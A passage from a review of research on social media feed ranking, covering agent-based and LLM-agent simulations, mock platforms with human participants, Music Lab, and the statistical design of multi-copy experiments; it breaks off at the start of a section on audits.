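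A simulation that learns reactions from data still relies on assumptions. X's own ranking influenced who saw the original posts and therefore who reacted to them. The ranking model is also not retrained on the simulated reactions, so the results describe only the immediate effect of a new formula. Li and Gao estimate that the strict gate would raise engagement per exposure by 37 per cent, but this figure is based on the same predictions used to choose which posts to promote, so a live test could give a much less favourable result.

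### When the network changes too

Agents in the simulations above never follow anyone new, unlike the people who switched to X's algorithmic feed. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms*, Koley and Digrajkar (2025) let the social network and the recommendations develop together. Their recommender is a neural network that retrains every five steps on the agents' changing connections and interactions.

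An agent is more likely to follow someone with similar interests or someone whose posts it has engaged with. With no previous engagement, the probability of following is 73 per cent if their interests match perfectly and 27 per cent if they have nothing in common. Agents sometimes come across unfamiliar material by chance, so they can form connections between groups.

Koley and Digrajkar ran 100 agents for 50 steps and switched the recommender on at step 10, 25 or 40. They measured transitivity, the tendency of two agents connected to the same third agent to be connected to each other. It was 0.27 when recommendations began at step 10 and 0.24 when they began at step 40. These values come from the paper's discussion, but the abstract reports the opposite direction. Late activation increased the variety of content by 9 per cent, while engagement differed by less than 8 per cent.

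The researchers' explanation is that early recommendations lead agents to similar people before those agents have formed connections elsewhere. If recommendations start later, some connections between groups already exist and tend to survive. A simpler recommender, which matched posts to interests, reduced transitivity by 9 per cent when it started late, compared with 10 per cent for the more complex one. Timing therefore mattered more than the choice between these two recommenders.

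The effect was smaller in larger populations, falling to 6 per cent with 5,000 agents and 5 per cent with 10,000, where it was no longer statistically significant. It also depended on the rule that similar agents follow each other. When the researchers removed that rule, clustering returned almost to its level without recommendations. A study of ranking methods should therefore give every method the same starting network and the same warm-up period. Otherwise, an apparent effect of the ranking may come from connections that users made before the ranking began.

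### PageRank and minority accounts

None of these simulations includes a PageRank feed. The closest evidence is *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, in which Espín-Noboa and colleagues applied PageRank and Twitter's Who to Follow method to artificial networks with a majority and a minority group. They varied how strongly each group preferred to follow its own members and how strongly people preferred already popular accounts.

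When majority members mostly followed one another, both methods placed fewer minority accounts near the top than the group's size would suggest. The minority's share of the top places roughly matched its share of the population when the majority had no preference, and exceeded it when the majority preferred to follow the minority.

Suppose, for example, that 80 majority accounts and 20 minority accounts each follow ten others. If nobody considers group membership, accounts in both groups average ten followers. Now suppose that each majority account gives nine of its ten follows to its own group, while each minority account still follows eight majority and two minority accounts. The average minority account now has 6 followers and the average majority account has 11. With the usual damping factor of 0.85, the average minority account's PageRank is 57.5 per cent of the average majority account's.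 PageRank does not use group membership, so this difference comes from the majority's preference for following its own group.

This evidence concerns the ranking of accounts, not posts. A feed that gave each post its author's score would also disadvantage minority members' posts, though time decay would weaken the effect.

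## Simulations with language-model agents

In the rule-following simulations, the effect of popularity ranking depended on which posts the researcher assumed people would like. Language-model agents replace that assumption with a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which takes in each post and generates a simulated user's reaction. These reactions can reflect the content and tone of a post, but they also depend on the model, the wording of its instructions and the actions the researcher allows.

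### One round, step by step

*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulates 500 users on a stripped-down version of Twitter. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) reuses the platform and describes an agent's turn in detail.

The program picks an agent and gives the language model that agent's persona, a written description of the user. Both teams based their personas on answers to the American National Election Studies, a large survey of US voters. One persona describes a 32-year-old data analyst from California who voted for Joe Biden, loves scientists, hates Donald Trump and likes wine tasting.

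The ranking method then selects ten posts, and the program adds them to the prompt, the text that the model receives. In Larooij and Törnberg's basic version, five of the posts come from accounts the agent follows, and five are high-engagement posts from accounts it does not follow.

The model chooses whether to repost one of the ten posts, share a news headline with a comment, or do nothing. If it reposts, the program shows it the author's short biography and follower count, and it then decides whether to follow the author.

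Finally, the program updates the repost counts and the follow network, which both affect later feeds. Ordinary code builds the feeds, so a researcher can swap one ranking method for another without changing the agents. The main drawback is that the simulations are slow. A run of 10,000 turns, or about 20 per agent, took several hours, and Larooij and Törnberg ran each version of the platform only five times.

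Researchers can build on OASIS, a platform Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024 that simulates sites like Twitter and Reddit with up to a million agents. It stores each agent's memory and turns the model's replies into actions such as likes and follows. Several of the studies below use its code, so they are not fully independent of one another.

### The first comparison of feeds

Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models*, were the first to compare feeds with language-model agents. They simulated roughly one day in July 2020 with 500 GPT-3.5 agents. Each agent followed 30 others, mostly with similar politics. Agents shared real news stories from that day, then liked and commented on one another's posts.

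The first feed ranked posts from followed accounts by their likes and comments. The second ranked posts from all accounts the same way. The third, a "bridging" feed, also included posts from all accounts but ranked each post by likes from members of the party opposed to the author's.

The researchers used an automated tool to score the toxicity of the conversations. They measured contact between the parties with the E-I index, which subtracts same-party interactions from cross-party ones and divides the result by the total. An index of −0.70 means that 15 per cent of interactions crossed party lines. The table converts all the index values into percentages.

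| Feed | Toxicity score | Comments across party lines | Likes across party lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts, by engagement | 0.09 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| All accounts, by engagement | 0.13 | 15% | 11% |
| All accounts, bridging | 0.07 | 66.5% | 41% |

The second and third feeds differ only in their ranking method, so the difference between their rows shows the effect of ranking. The first feed uses a different candidate pool. The bridging feed had about half the toxicity and more than four times the share of cross-party comments. Some of the increase in cross-party likes follows from the design, because the feed promotes posts that have already received such likes. None of the three feeds was chronological.

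The toxicity of the second feed was close to the average for English-language tweets from the United States, but this is weak evidence of realism because a different prompt could have produced a different level. The researchers prompted commenting agents to choose a post they would react to emotionally and allowed them to swear, lie and make "personal attacks". All three feeds used the same prompt, so the prompt alone cannot explain the differences between them, though it may have enlarged them.

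### Six attempts to fix a bare platform

Larooij and Törnberg tested whether familiar problems would appear on a platform that had only posting, reposting and following, and three did. Only about 8 per cent of follows between partisans crossed party lines. The top tenth of users had 75 to 80 per cent of all followers, and a tenth of posts received 90 per cent of reposts. More partisan users also had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in follower numbers. The correlation was close to zero in one of the five runs.

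They then tested extreme versions of six changes to find the most each could achieve. Four changed which strangers' posts filled half of the feed, and two hid information from the agents.

| Change | Followers of the most-followed user | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | |
| Show strangers' posts newest first | 56 | Partisan users gained more influence |
| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | No measurable effect on echo chambers or partisan influence |
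| Favour posts from the other party | 188 | Little change |
| Favour empathetic, reasoned posts | 168 | Cross-party follows rose to 13%; partisan users lost influence; attention became slightly less equal overall |
| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | Agents reposted and followed more |
| Hide biographies | 192 | Little change |

The chronological feed spread attention most evenly. The average user still had 6.9 followers, but the Gini coefficient for followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51. However, the feed did not reduce the separation between the parties, and it strengthened the link between partisanship and influence. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more against a neutral background, though they did not test this.

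They conclude that these problems can arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms" and may come from the architecture of social media itself. Their results support this for echo chambers, which persisted under the chronological feed, but not for unequal attention. The basic platform had a recommendation algorithm that filled half of every feed with popular posts by strangers, and replacing it with time order removed much of the inequality.

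### What the agents could not do

A serious objection to the broader conclusion is that the agents could take only a few actions. They could not like a post, reply to it or unfollow anyone. Showing them posts from the other party could not start a conversation, so the simulation could not detect one of the main benefits that supporters of such exposure hope for.

Agents also hardly ever did nothing. On the basic platform, they reposted in 52.5 per cent of turns, wrote a post in 47.4 per cent and did nothing in about 0.1 per cent. Real users give no visible response to most posts they see. The agents' frequent reposting gives popular posts far more chances to increase their lead over other posts.

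The order of actions also matters. Larooij and Törnberg argue that emotional reposting builds the follow network, which then determines what people see. But as Michailidis and colleagues describe the platform, agents can follow someone only after reposting that person. The program therefore guarantees a link between reposting and following, whereas people on a real site also follow accounts through friendships, searches and suggestions.

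Larooij and Törnberg defend the bare design as a minimal model, intended to find the simplest conditions that produce the known patterns, and describe their findings as a starting point for further research. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that reposting and following can be enough to create an echo chamber. It does not show that real echo chambers form this way, or that the six changes would have as little effect on a platform where people can talk to one another.

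### Changing only the personas

Michailidis and colleagues tested whether the personas were causing the separation. They kept the platform fixed and removed, in turn, statements about whom the agent loves and hates, which party it identifies with, and how it voted. Even the most reduced personas included the agent's ideology, such as "slightly liberal", and the issues it considered important.

When agents had full personas, almost no follows crossed party lines. As the researchers removed statements from the personas, the share of cross-party follows rose towards 21.5 per cent, the rate in a study of US state legislators on Twitter. The largest increase came after they had removed both the love-and-hate lists and the party label. Removing the same statements only from the public biographies, which other agents see, made little difference, so the separation came mainly from how each agent's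 own instructions described that agent.

These results come from the feed that favours posts from the other party, and the pattern was the same under a chronological feed. In Larooij and Törnberg's study, favouring the other party's posts had little effect. This may be due more to the agents than to the feed, since deleting a few sentences changed the network far more than the feed had.

Michailidis and colleagues also gave the agents a questionnaire before they interacted. With full personas, the gap between agents' feelings towards the two parties was 15 degrees wider than among the survey respondents they represented. Every Democratic agent described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican agent described Democrats the same way. The researchers suspect that surveys record people's positions on an issue but not how much they care about it, while a model treats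 each line of a persona as an instruction. Adding "You love soccer" or "You hate soccer" to every persona did not make the agents less partisan.

No version of the personas matched all the human data. Removing the love-and-hate lists made the agents' feelings towards the parties match the survey but left the network divided. Removing enough of the persona to make the network resemble real ones made the agents' feelings milder than the respondents'. The real networks are also imperfect targets because they consist of politicians and their followers, who are probably more partisan than ordinary users.

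### How many actions an agent may take

A limit on activity can hide a difference between ranking methods. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) compared a chronological feed with two recommenders based on OASIS. Both chose posts similar to the agent's profile and recent activity, one using a general text-matching model and the other a model trained on Twitter data. Agents saw ten posts at a time during a fictional mayoral election.

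The researchers first allowed each agent up to 12 actions per round. Agents took between 11 and 12 under all three feeds, with no meaningful difference. Because they were using nearly their whole allowance, no feed could produce much more activity than another. The researchers therefore raised the limit to 20, and activity then differed between the feeds.

| Setting | Chronological | General recommender | Twitter-trained recommender |
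|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 12 actions | 11.21 | 11.37 | 11.41 |
| Limit of 20 actions | 15.60 | 16.38 | 16.91 |
| Strict instruction to act realistically | 10.08 | 10.63 | 10.70 |
| Same instruction, with reasoning before acting | 2.11 | 2.09 | 2.14 |
| Strict instruction, larger model | 12.95 | 14.87 | 16.24 |

With the higher limit, the Twitter-trained recommender produced 8 per cent more actions than the chronological feed, a statistically significant difference. But more than 16 actions on ten posts is implausible for a person. When the researchers instructed agents to behave realistically, activity fell and the difference was no longer significant. When agents also had to reason before acting, they took about two actions each, and activity was practically equal on the two feeds.

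The larger model, with 9 billion parameters instead of 4 billion, showed the opposite pattern. Under the strict instruction, it took 25 per cent more actions with the Twitter-trained recommender than with the chronological feed. This difference also disappeared when the model had to reason first.

So a researcher could report no effect, a small one or a large one from the same three feeds. The row with two actions looks most like human behaviour, but Sarangi and colleagues had no human data to help them choose between the settings. The comparison probably doesn't isolate ranking either, because the chronological feed showed only posts from followed accounts, and the researchers don't mention this restriction for the recommenders.

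### Which model plays the users

Most of these studies run every agent on one model, which can make a tendency of that model look like a property of social media. Sarangi and colleagues also rebuilt an earlier echo-chamber simulation in which agents' opinions came to resemble their neighbours'. In a Twitter-like version, the correlation between an agent's opinion and its neighbours' was 0.41 with GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 with a small Qwen model. The Qwen agents still changed their opinions, but they did not form like-minded neighbourhoods.

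Roytburg and Ippolito put different language models in the same network, using the Reddit-style feed they had adapted. They took their personas from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rotated which model played which persona. With two models in a network, the choice of model explained 10.2 per cent of the variation in comments per post, and the persona explained 8.6 per cent. With four models, the figures were 31.7 and 5.6 per cent. Agents run by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b received 1.42 times their fair share of comments.

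Mixing models therefore does not automatically make a simulation more realistic. A feed that shows more posts by gpt-oss agents may produce more comments because of how those agents write. Researchers who mix models need to balance them across personas, as Roytburg and Ippolito did, and across ranking methods.

### Position in a prompt and position on a screen

The largest effect in any of these studies came from moving posts up the feed. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) used OASIS to test ways of getting people to engage with reliable news. Nearly 14,000 agents, all run by GPT-4o-mini, each received 20 feeds of 40 real tweets. They could like, comment, repost or follow, but not write their own posts.

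Agents with an unmodified feed engaged with news 0.027 times per feed. Replacing two random posts with news raised this to 0.227, and replacing four raised it to 0.363. Displaying two news posts as if celebrities had written them gave 0.347. Moving the two added news posts to first and third place raised engagement to 1.618, about seven times the rate for the same posts at random positions.

Li and colleagues excluded agents that never acted, which left 2,447 in the control group and 2,878 in the group with news at the top. Because the feeds evidently affected who was excluded, the groups were no longer strictly randomized. Excluding these agents probably made the control group look more active than it was, so the exclusion cannot explain the increase.

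A more basic problem is that the agent receives all 40 posts at once, as one long text, and then chooses its actions. A person has to scroll, which takes time and effort, and may stop before reaching a low-ranked post.

Agents strongly favoured the top of the feed. In the control group, 70 per cent of engagement went to the first three posts, and the first post received the same amount whether or not it was news. Language models are known to use some parts of a long text more than others, which could produce this pattern even if they do not process a feed as people do. People also favour the top of a feed, but for different reasons, so Li and colleagues advise caution about the size of the effect, which may differ between agents and people.

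Researchers could separate a post's position in the prompt from its position on the screen by shuffling the posts in the prompt and labeling each with its screen position. If agents still preferred the posts that came first in the text, they would be responding to the order of the prompt. Researchers could also show the agent one post at a time and let it stop, so that it could easily miss low-ranked posts. Until someone runs such a test, simulations of this kind are better suited to comparing which posts enter a feed than the order in which they appear.

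### A comparison with a human experiment

Li and colleagues compared some of their results with human behaviour. In a YouTube field experiment by Yu and colleagues (2024), each percentage point of news added to people's recommendations raised news's share of the videos they watched by 1.36 points. In the simulation, each extra point of news in the feed raised news engagement by 1.33 points with two added posts and by 1.11 points with four.

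These figures are close, but an agent that picked posts at random would score about 1, because its engagement would rise in proportion to the supply of news. Morini and colleagues' agents, which have no preferences, would also come close to the human result, so the match is weak evidence that language-model agents behave like people.

The two studies also measured different behaviors, watching videos in one and liking or reposting tweets in the other. The comparison covers only added news. Li and colleagues knew of no comparable human experiment on moving news to the top, the change with by far the largest simulated effect.

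### Recommendations and polarization

*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) studied who receives a post rather than how a feed orders it. Its 100 agents discussed remote work. In each round, one agent wrote a post, its connections read it, and each reader reported an updated opinion.

The researchers compared this baseline with two kinds of recommendation. One added permanent connections to the network before the discussion began. The other showed each post to four additional agents without changing the network. For both, they chose agents either by their shared connections or by a version of personalised PageRank that favoured paths between agents with similar opinions.

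Polarization was measured as the variance of opinions about remote work on a scale from −1 to 1, which does not capture affective polarization. The variance ended at 0.64 in the baseline, and recommendations raised it by 0.05 to 0.12. The largest increase came from showing posts to additional agents chosen by personalised PageRank.

Part of the increase came from agents reading more posts. An average agent had five connections, so four extra readers nearly doubled the audience for each post. When the researchers stopped each simulation after the same number of exposures, the increases shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08. A study that compares a group with a recommender to a group without one should match exposures in this way. Otherwise, researchers may attribute to the algorithm an effect that any additional reading would have caused.

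The agents were also unusually easy to influence. Even those instructed that they were "very set in your view" changed their opinion after 33 to 51 per cent of posts, depending on the model. They had no memory of earlier posts and had to report an opinion after each one. Guess and colleagues found no such shift in the political attitudes of people whose feeds they changed. Simulations with agents this easy to influence are likely to exaggerate how quickly recommendations can polarize people.

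### What would count as validation

Realistic writing is the easiest standard to meet. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed participants pairs of Reddit discussions, one written by users and one generated by a language model. Participants mistook the generated discussion for the human one 39 per cent of the time. This result is useful evidence for studying conversation, but a model can write a convincing comment on a post that the person it represents would have ignored.

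Reproducing a familiar pattern does not show that a simulation's agents are realistic if almost any agent would produce that pattern. Larooij and Törnberg's agents produced a very unequal distribution of reposts, but popularity ranking concentrated attention even when agents chose posts at random. Language models may also reproduce echo chambers because their training data described them. Checking a simulation against several human benchmarks at once, as Michailidis and colleagues recommend, helps because a setting adjusted to match one can fail the others.

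Simulations used to study ranking methods should be tested on whether they predict what happens when the ranking changes. Researchers would fix the model, personas, prompts and action limit, publish the predicted effect of each feed, and then run the experiment with people. Li and colleagues propose a test of this kind. Publishing the predictions first prevents researchers from adjusting the settings until the simulation matches the results, and it ensures that the results were not in the model's training data.

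The prediction should also be one that a simpler model would get wrong. A model with random agents could predict that adding news to a feed increases engagement with news, but not which of two equally visible posts people prefer. Predicting no change is just as important. A simulation of a chronological feed should reproduce both the fall in time spent that Guess and colleagues measured on Facebook and Instagram and the lack of any detectable effect on attitudes.

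Before testing a simulated difference between feeds on people, researchers can check whether it persists after changes that should not matter, such as using another model of similar ability or rewording the same persona. Michailidis and colleagues cite a study in which writing personas as prose instead of a bulleted list changed agents' rate of cooperation by up to 76 percentage points. If such a change reverses the order of two ranking methods, the simulation provides no stable prediction to test on people.

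A successful test would validate a simulation only for the kind of change tested. If a simulation correctly predicts how people respond to more news, that is not evidence that it can predict the effect of moving news up the feed, let alone whether a year on that feed would change how people feel about the other political party.

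## Mock platforms with human participants

A mock platform is a site built to look like social media. Its users are people rather than simulated agents, so researchers don't have to assume how someone would react to a post. The researchers still choose the posts and the ranking method, and can log everything that appears on each participant's screen.

Mock platforms sacrifice realism. Participants are usually paid to spend a few minutes among strangers' posts. They have no friends or habits on the site and no reputation to protect, and most never come back. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to experiment on social media, concludes that highly controlled settings are precise but lack ecological validity, meaning that behaviour in them may not match behaviour in ordinary life.

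Participants on mock platforms react to far more of the posts they see than ordinary users do. Layout accounts for some of this. On Yourfeed, a mock platform with a scrolling feed, 876 participants shared 7.7 per cent of posts and liked 12.1 per cent (Epstein and Lin, 2022). In an earlier study that used survey software, which typically shows posts one at a time, the figures were 32.5 and about 31 per cent. The two studies differed in other ways too, but a feed lets people scroll past a post. Even Yourfeed's rates are well above those on X, where the average post in Li and Gao's collection had fewer than two likes per hundred views. A popularity ranking on a mock platform is therefore based on much more engagement per view than the same ranking would be on a live one.

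### Four tools

**Yourfeed** gives researchers the most control over ranking. It shows posts in random order by default, but researchers can upload their own ranking algorithms and randomly assign participants to them. It also records how long each post is viewable. Participants don't interact directly, posts have no authors, and clicking "share" does not send the post to anyone. Participants can still influence one another indirectly, because the like and share counts can be real totals from other participants, and an uploaded algorithm can rank posts by their reactions.

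**The Misinformation Game** is one of three tools reviewed in *A primer on open-source, experimental social media simulation software* (2024). Researchers use a spreadsheet to set each post's text, source and like count, and participants gain or lose simulated followers depending on how they react. The tool offers no choice of ranking methods, and posts appear either in random order or in an order fixed by the researcher. Participants do not interact with each other. A researcher could calculate a ranking beforehand and enter it as a fixed order, but the feed would not respond to what participants did unless the researcher edited the tool's code, which is public. In a trial with 48 people and one post per page, participants reacted to 83 per cent of posts, and about 70 per cent agreed that the simulation felt realistic.

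**VIRENA** imitates Instagram, Facebook, Reddit, X and two messaging apps. Several participants can use the same copy at once and reply to one another, alongside agents run by language models. It logs when each participant saw each item and how long they attended to each post. *VIRENA* (Hoes, Klüser and Gilardi, October 2026) describes a version with no ranking methods, in which researchers can only fix the order of posts or randomise it. Chronological, engagement-based and personalised feeds are planned.

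**Magpie Social** is a private Mastodon server, disconnected from the wider network. Alister, Ransom and colleagues used it in *The impact of engagement and partisan influence campaigns* (2025) to study political trolls, not ranking, and every participant had a newest-first feed. The 311 people who completed the study talked to one another for three days. They were paid for 30 minutes a day, yet nearly a quarter of daily contributions lasted 45 minutes or more, so a mock platform can hold people's interest. Participants also finished the study believing that Americans agreed with one another more than they had previously thought, and many attributed this to the lack of an algorithm, adverts and "mean people". Without a comparison feed, the study cannot show whether chronological ranking contributed to the change.

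| Tool | Ranking methods on offer | Custom ranking | Do participants meet? | Dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yourfeed | Random order by default | Yes, by uploading an algorithm | No | Recorded |
| The Misinformation Game | No choice of ranking: random or fixed order | Only as a fixed order, or by editing the code | No | Recorded |
| VIRENA | No choice of ranking yet: random or fixed order | Only as a fixed order | Yes, live | Recorded |
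| Magpie Social | No choice of ranking: newest first for everyone | Not offered | Yes, over three days | Not reported |

None of the four both offers a choice of ranking methods and lets participants talk to one another. A team that wants both has to build its own site or modify an existing one.

### The same post in ten positions

The simplest ranking experiment keeps the posts the same and changes only their positions. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, did this with r/popular, the feed Reddit shows to logged-out visitors. They captured the feed's top ten posts at five different times and made ten versions of each set by rotating the posts, so every post appeared once in every position. Rotation uses only ten of the more than three million possible orders, and it mostly keeps each post beside the same neighbours.

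Each of the 585 participants saw screenshots of three sets of posts and had two minutes per set to choose one to three they would like to read. A post's odds of being chosen were about 40 per cent lower in the lower half of the feed than in first place. Participants chose the top post about 36 per cent of the time and a given post in the lower half about 23 per cent of the time, or roughly a third less often. This drop is smaller than the drop in odds because odds are the chance that a post is chosen divided by the chance that it is not.

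Few participants seemed aware of this. Only 4.6 per cent named position as a reason for their choices, while 94 per cent named the content. Position also made no detectable difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought a post was. Showing or hiding the numbers of upvotes and comments had no clear effect either, though all ten posts were among the most popular on Reddit, so participants may have learned little from the numbers.

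The effect is probably larger on a live feed. Participants had only ten posts to look at and plenty of time, and were told to choose at least one, whereas people scrolling on a phone often stop before they reach a low-ranked post.

Chan and colleagues' participants seem to have favoured the first posts in a feed much less strongly than the language-model agents that Li and colleagues tested, although the tasks and feed lengths were too different for a direct comparison. The participants made 35 per cent of their selections from the first three posts, where an even spread would have given 30 per cent. The agents gave 70 per cent of their engagement to the first three posts in a feed of 40, where an even spread would have given 7.5 per cent.

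### Looking and clicking

*Fleeting Attention While Scrolling* analysed dwell time for more than 42,000 views of images on a simulated site like Instagram, and most posts stayed in view for less than a second. Epstein and Lin's participants spent the most time on the first post and the least on the last. A ranking that uses dwell time as a sign of interest therefore has to correct for position, or it will keep promoting the posts it already placed at the top.

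People also look at different posts from the ones they react to. In *Quantifying attention via dwell time and engagement*, participants in an online experiment lingered more on sensational posts than on credible ones, but preferred to engage with credible ones. In *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026) cut political posts off after about 100 characters and counted clicks on "Read more" as attention. Across one British and three American studies, participants' politics predicted their likes and shares much better than it predicted what they opened. On this evidence, ranking by engagement would give people a more one-sided feed than ranking by attention, while ranking by dwell time could give them a more sensational one. Both papers measured behaviour but did not test feeds ranked by it.

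*What Is the Gap Between Attention and Engagement on Social Media* (Bruns, 2026), a report from a June conference, describes an experiment by Jiyoun Suk in which about 1,000 people saw engagement-based, newest-first or random feeds on Truman, a mock platform where all the other users are scripted. Longer viewing rarely led to a like or comment under any of the feeds, and political posts were 67 per cent less likely than other posts to receive a like. The type of feed changed what people saw but not how they turned attention into engagement. If that holds up, researchers could measure how people react to each kind of post once and reuse the result in simulations of several ranking methods. However, Bruns gives no margins of error, so modest differences between the feeds remain possible.

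### Five ways to choose three posts

The most direct recent comparison of ranking methods is by Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2026), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*. They first had 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, vote up, vote down or ignore 72 short arguments on six topics. A further 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on those topics, saw feeds of three posts, and stated their beliefs again. The votes from the first group determined which posts the second group saw:

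- random posts
- posts with the most engagement of any kind
- posts that the participant's own political side approved of (personalised engagement)
- posts that both sides approved of (bridging)
- posts expected to make the group's judgements more accurate ("intelligence-based" ranking).

The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* reports that the personalised feed left participants with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other feed, although they rated its posts as more insightful. The bridging feed increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases, and the intelligence-based feed improved factual judgements compared with the random and engagement-based feeds.

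Each feed had only three posts, so most people could read everything, and these effects probably came from which posts appeared rather than their order. Participants also answered soon after reading, on topics they had just been asked about. On Facebook and Instagram, changing people's feeds for months produced no detectable change in political attitudes. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the choice of posts can change beliefs than that it does so in daily life.

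*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) let participants change the ranking of personalised news lists by clicking on and highlighting items. When the algorithm gave more weight to engagement and personalisation, the items that users with more extreme views consumed became more popular. In an experiment like this, early participants alter what later ones see, so the results of a single run may depend on who happened to arrive first.

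### Music Lab's parallel worlds

Music Lab ran several copies of the same website in 2004 and 2005. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports on its 14,341 visitors, mostly teenagers and young adults, who could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of visitors to an independent group, who saw nothing about other people's choices. They divided the rest equally among eight "worlds", with about 700 people in each. Visitors could see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song, but not the download counts from the other seven. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so any difference in a song's success between worlds came from chance and from people following one another.

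Two experiments used this design. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor, with the download counts beside them. In the second, they appeared in a single column ranked by popularity, with the most downloaded song at the top.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, as measured by the Gini coefficient. Inequality was higher still when the site ranked the songs. Success also became harder to predict. The researchers measured this by taking a song's share of all downloads in each world and averaging the differences between every pair of worlds. If a song had 2 per cent of downloads in one world, 5 per cent in a second and 11 per cent in a third, the differences would be 3, 6 and 9 points, and its unpredictability would be 6 points. By this measure, the worlds differed more than chance would explain,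 and they differed more when the site ranked the songs.

Quality still affected how well songs did. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group, and found that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other outcome was possible. This result falls between those of the simulations in which popularity ranking rewarded good posts and those in which it rewarded lucky ones.

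The evidence about ranking itself is weaker than the evidence about seeing other people's choices. Salganik and colleagues randomly assigned visitors to see download counts or not, but they did not randomly assign them to ranked or unranked songs, because the second experiment, which introduced ranking, started when the first ended. Visitors to the second experiment came from different parts of the recruiting website, and 74 per cent were female, compared with 36 per cent in the first. The layout also changed from three columns to one. Salganik and colleagues do not think the recruitment differences had a substantial effect, but a new study could avoid the doubt by running ranked and unranked worlds at the same time.

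A later Music Lab experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, had 12,207 participants and showed some of them a version of the site in which the researchers had inverted the songs' popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

### Two methods, twenty copies

Suppose researchers want to know whether popularity ranking makes discussions more hostile than time-based ranking. They set up 20 copies of a mock platform with the same starting posts and randomly choose ten copies for each method. They then assign 1,000 participants to the copies at random, 50 to each, and run all the copies during the same three days, so that any news event affects both methods. Each copy's feed uses only the posts and likes from that copy. At the end, they calculate the share of hostile replies in each copy.

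A study that splits 1,000 participants into 20 copies of a mock platform, with 50 people in each, has only 20 independent results. If someone in one copy starts an argument on the first morning and a few likes push it to the top, the other 49 people see it, and many of their replies will be angrier than they would have been in another copy. Counting those 50 people as 50 independent results would count the effect of one argument many times.

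The size of the problem depends on the intraclass correlation, *ρ*, which is the share of the variation in people's behaviour that comes from differences between copies using the same method. The participants are worth as much as this number of unconnected people:

**equivalent number = total participants ÷ (1 + (participants per copy − 1) × ρ)**

The table uses an invented *ρ* of 0.05, meaning that 95 per cent of the variation is between people within a copy. The last column gives the approximate chance, which should be 5 per cent, that researchers who treat participants as independent will find a "significant" difference when the two methods are equally good.

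| Copies | Participants per copy | Total participants | Equivalent number | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 39 | 70% |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 290 | 29% |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 336 | 42% |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 580 | 29% |

Doubling the number of copies of the platform doubles the effective sample size, but doubling the number of people in each copy adds little. With 20 copies, the effective sample size cannot exceed 400, however many people take part.

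Researchers can remove the false alarms by comparing copies. They average the ten results for each method and take the difference. If the method made no difference, the labels "popularity" and "time-based" would be arbitrary, so the researchers can relabel the copies in every possible way and count how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten copies from twenty, but only 20 ways to choose three from six. With six copies, even the most lopsided result would occur by chance a tenth of the time, counting differences in either direction. A study needs at least four copies per method for this test to reach the usual 5 per cent threshold.

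The Magpie Social study tested each of its three conditions in a single community, each in a different week. After the week with right-wing trolls, participants' beliefs were 1.32 points further right on a 100-point scale than after the week without trolls, adjusting for their starting beliefs. The statistical test used individuals rather than communities as the unit of analysis. The trolls may have caused the shift, but so might a few persuasive participants who happened to join that week. Alister and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. The most useful next step would be to repeat each condition in several communities.

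The person is the right unit when participants cannot affect one another. They could not do so in Chan and colleagues' screenshot study or in Music Lab's independent group, which is why Salganik and colleagues needed only one copy of that group. In the experiment by Burton and colleagues, the second group's feeds did not depend on one another either, though all of them depended on the same 500 voters. When participants can reply to each other, or one person's likes can move a post in another person's feed, the copy of the platform becomes the unit. VIRENA's procedure suits this case because it assigns everyone in a waiting room to the same condition together. Epstein and Lin suggest a similar design for Yourfeed, with ten worlds ranked by engagement, ten ranked by dwell time and a randomly ordered control group.

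Running many copies of a mock platform is expensive. Magpie Social paid participants up to $38.25 each for the week, so 1,000 people would cost up to $38,250, not including the cost of building and moderating the site. Researchers on a fixed budget have to choose between more copies and larger ones, and the best choice depends on the outcome they are studying. Fifty people per copy are enough to measure the tone of a conversation, but too few to study which posts become popular. In Music Lab's second experiment, visitors downloaded an average of 1.4 songs each, so a copy with 50 people would have produced about 70 downloads across 48 songs, and the most popular song might have led by only one or two downloads.

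## Audits of deployed feeds and surveys of users

On a commercial platform, unlike a mock one, researchers have to work out from the outside what the ranking method does. They audit a deployed feed by comparing the posts it shows with another set of posts, and they survey users for their opinions of the results.

### Two feeds for the same user

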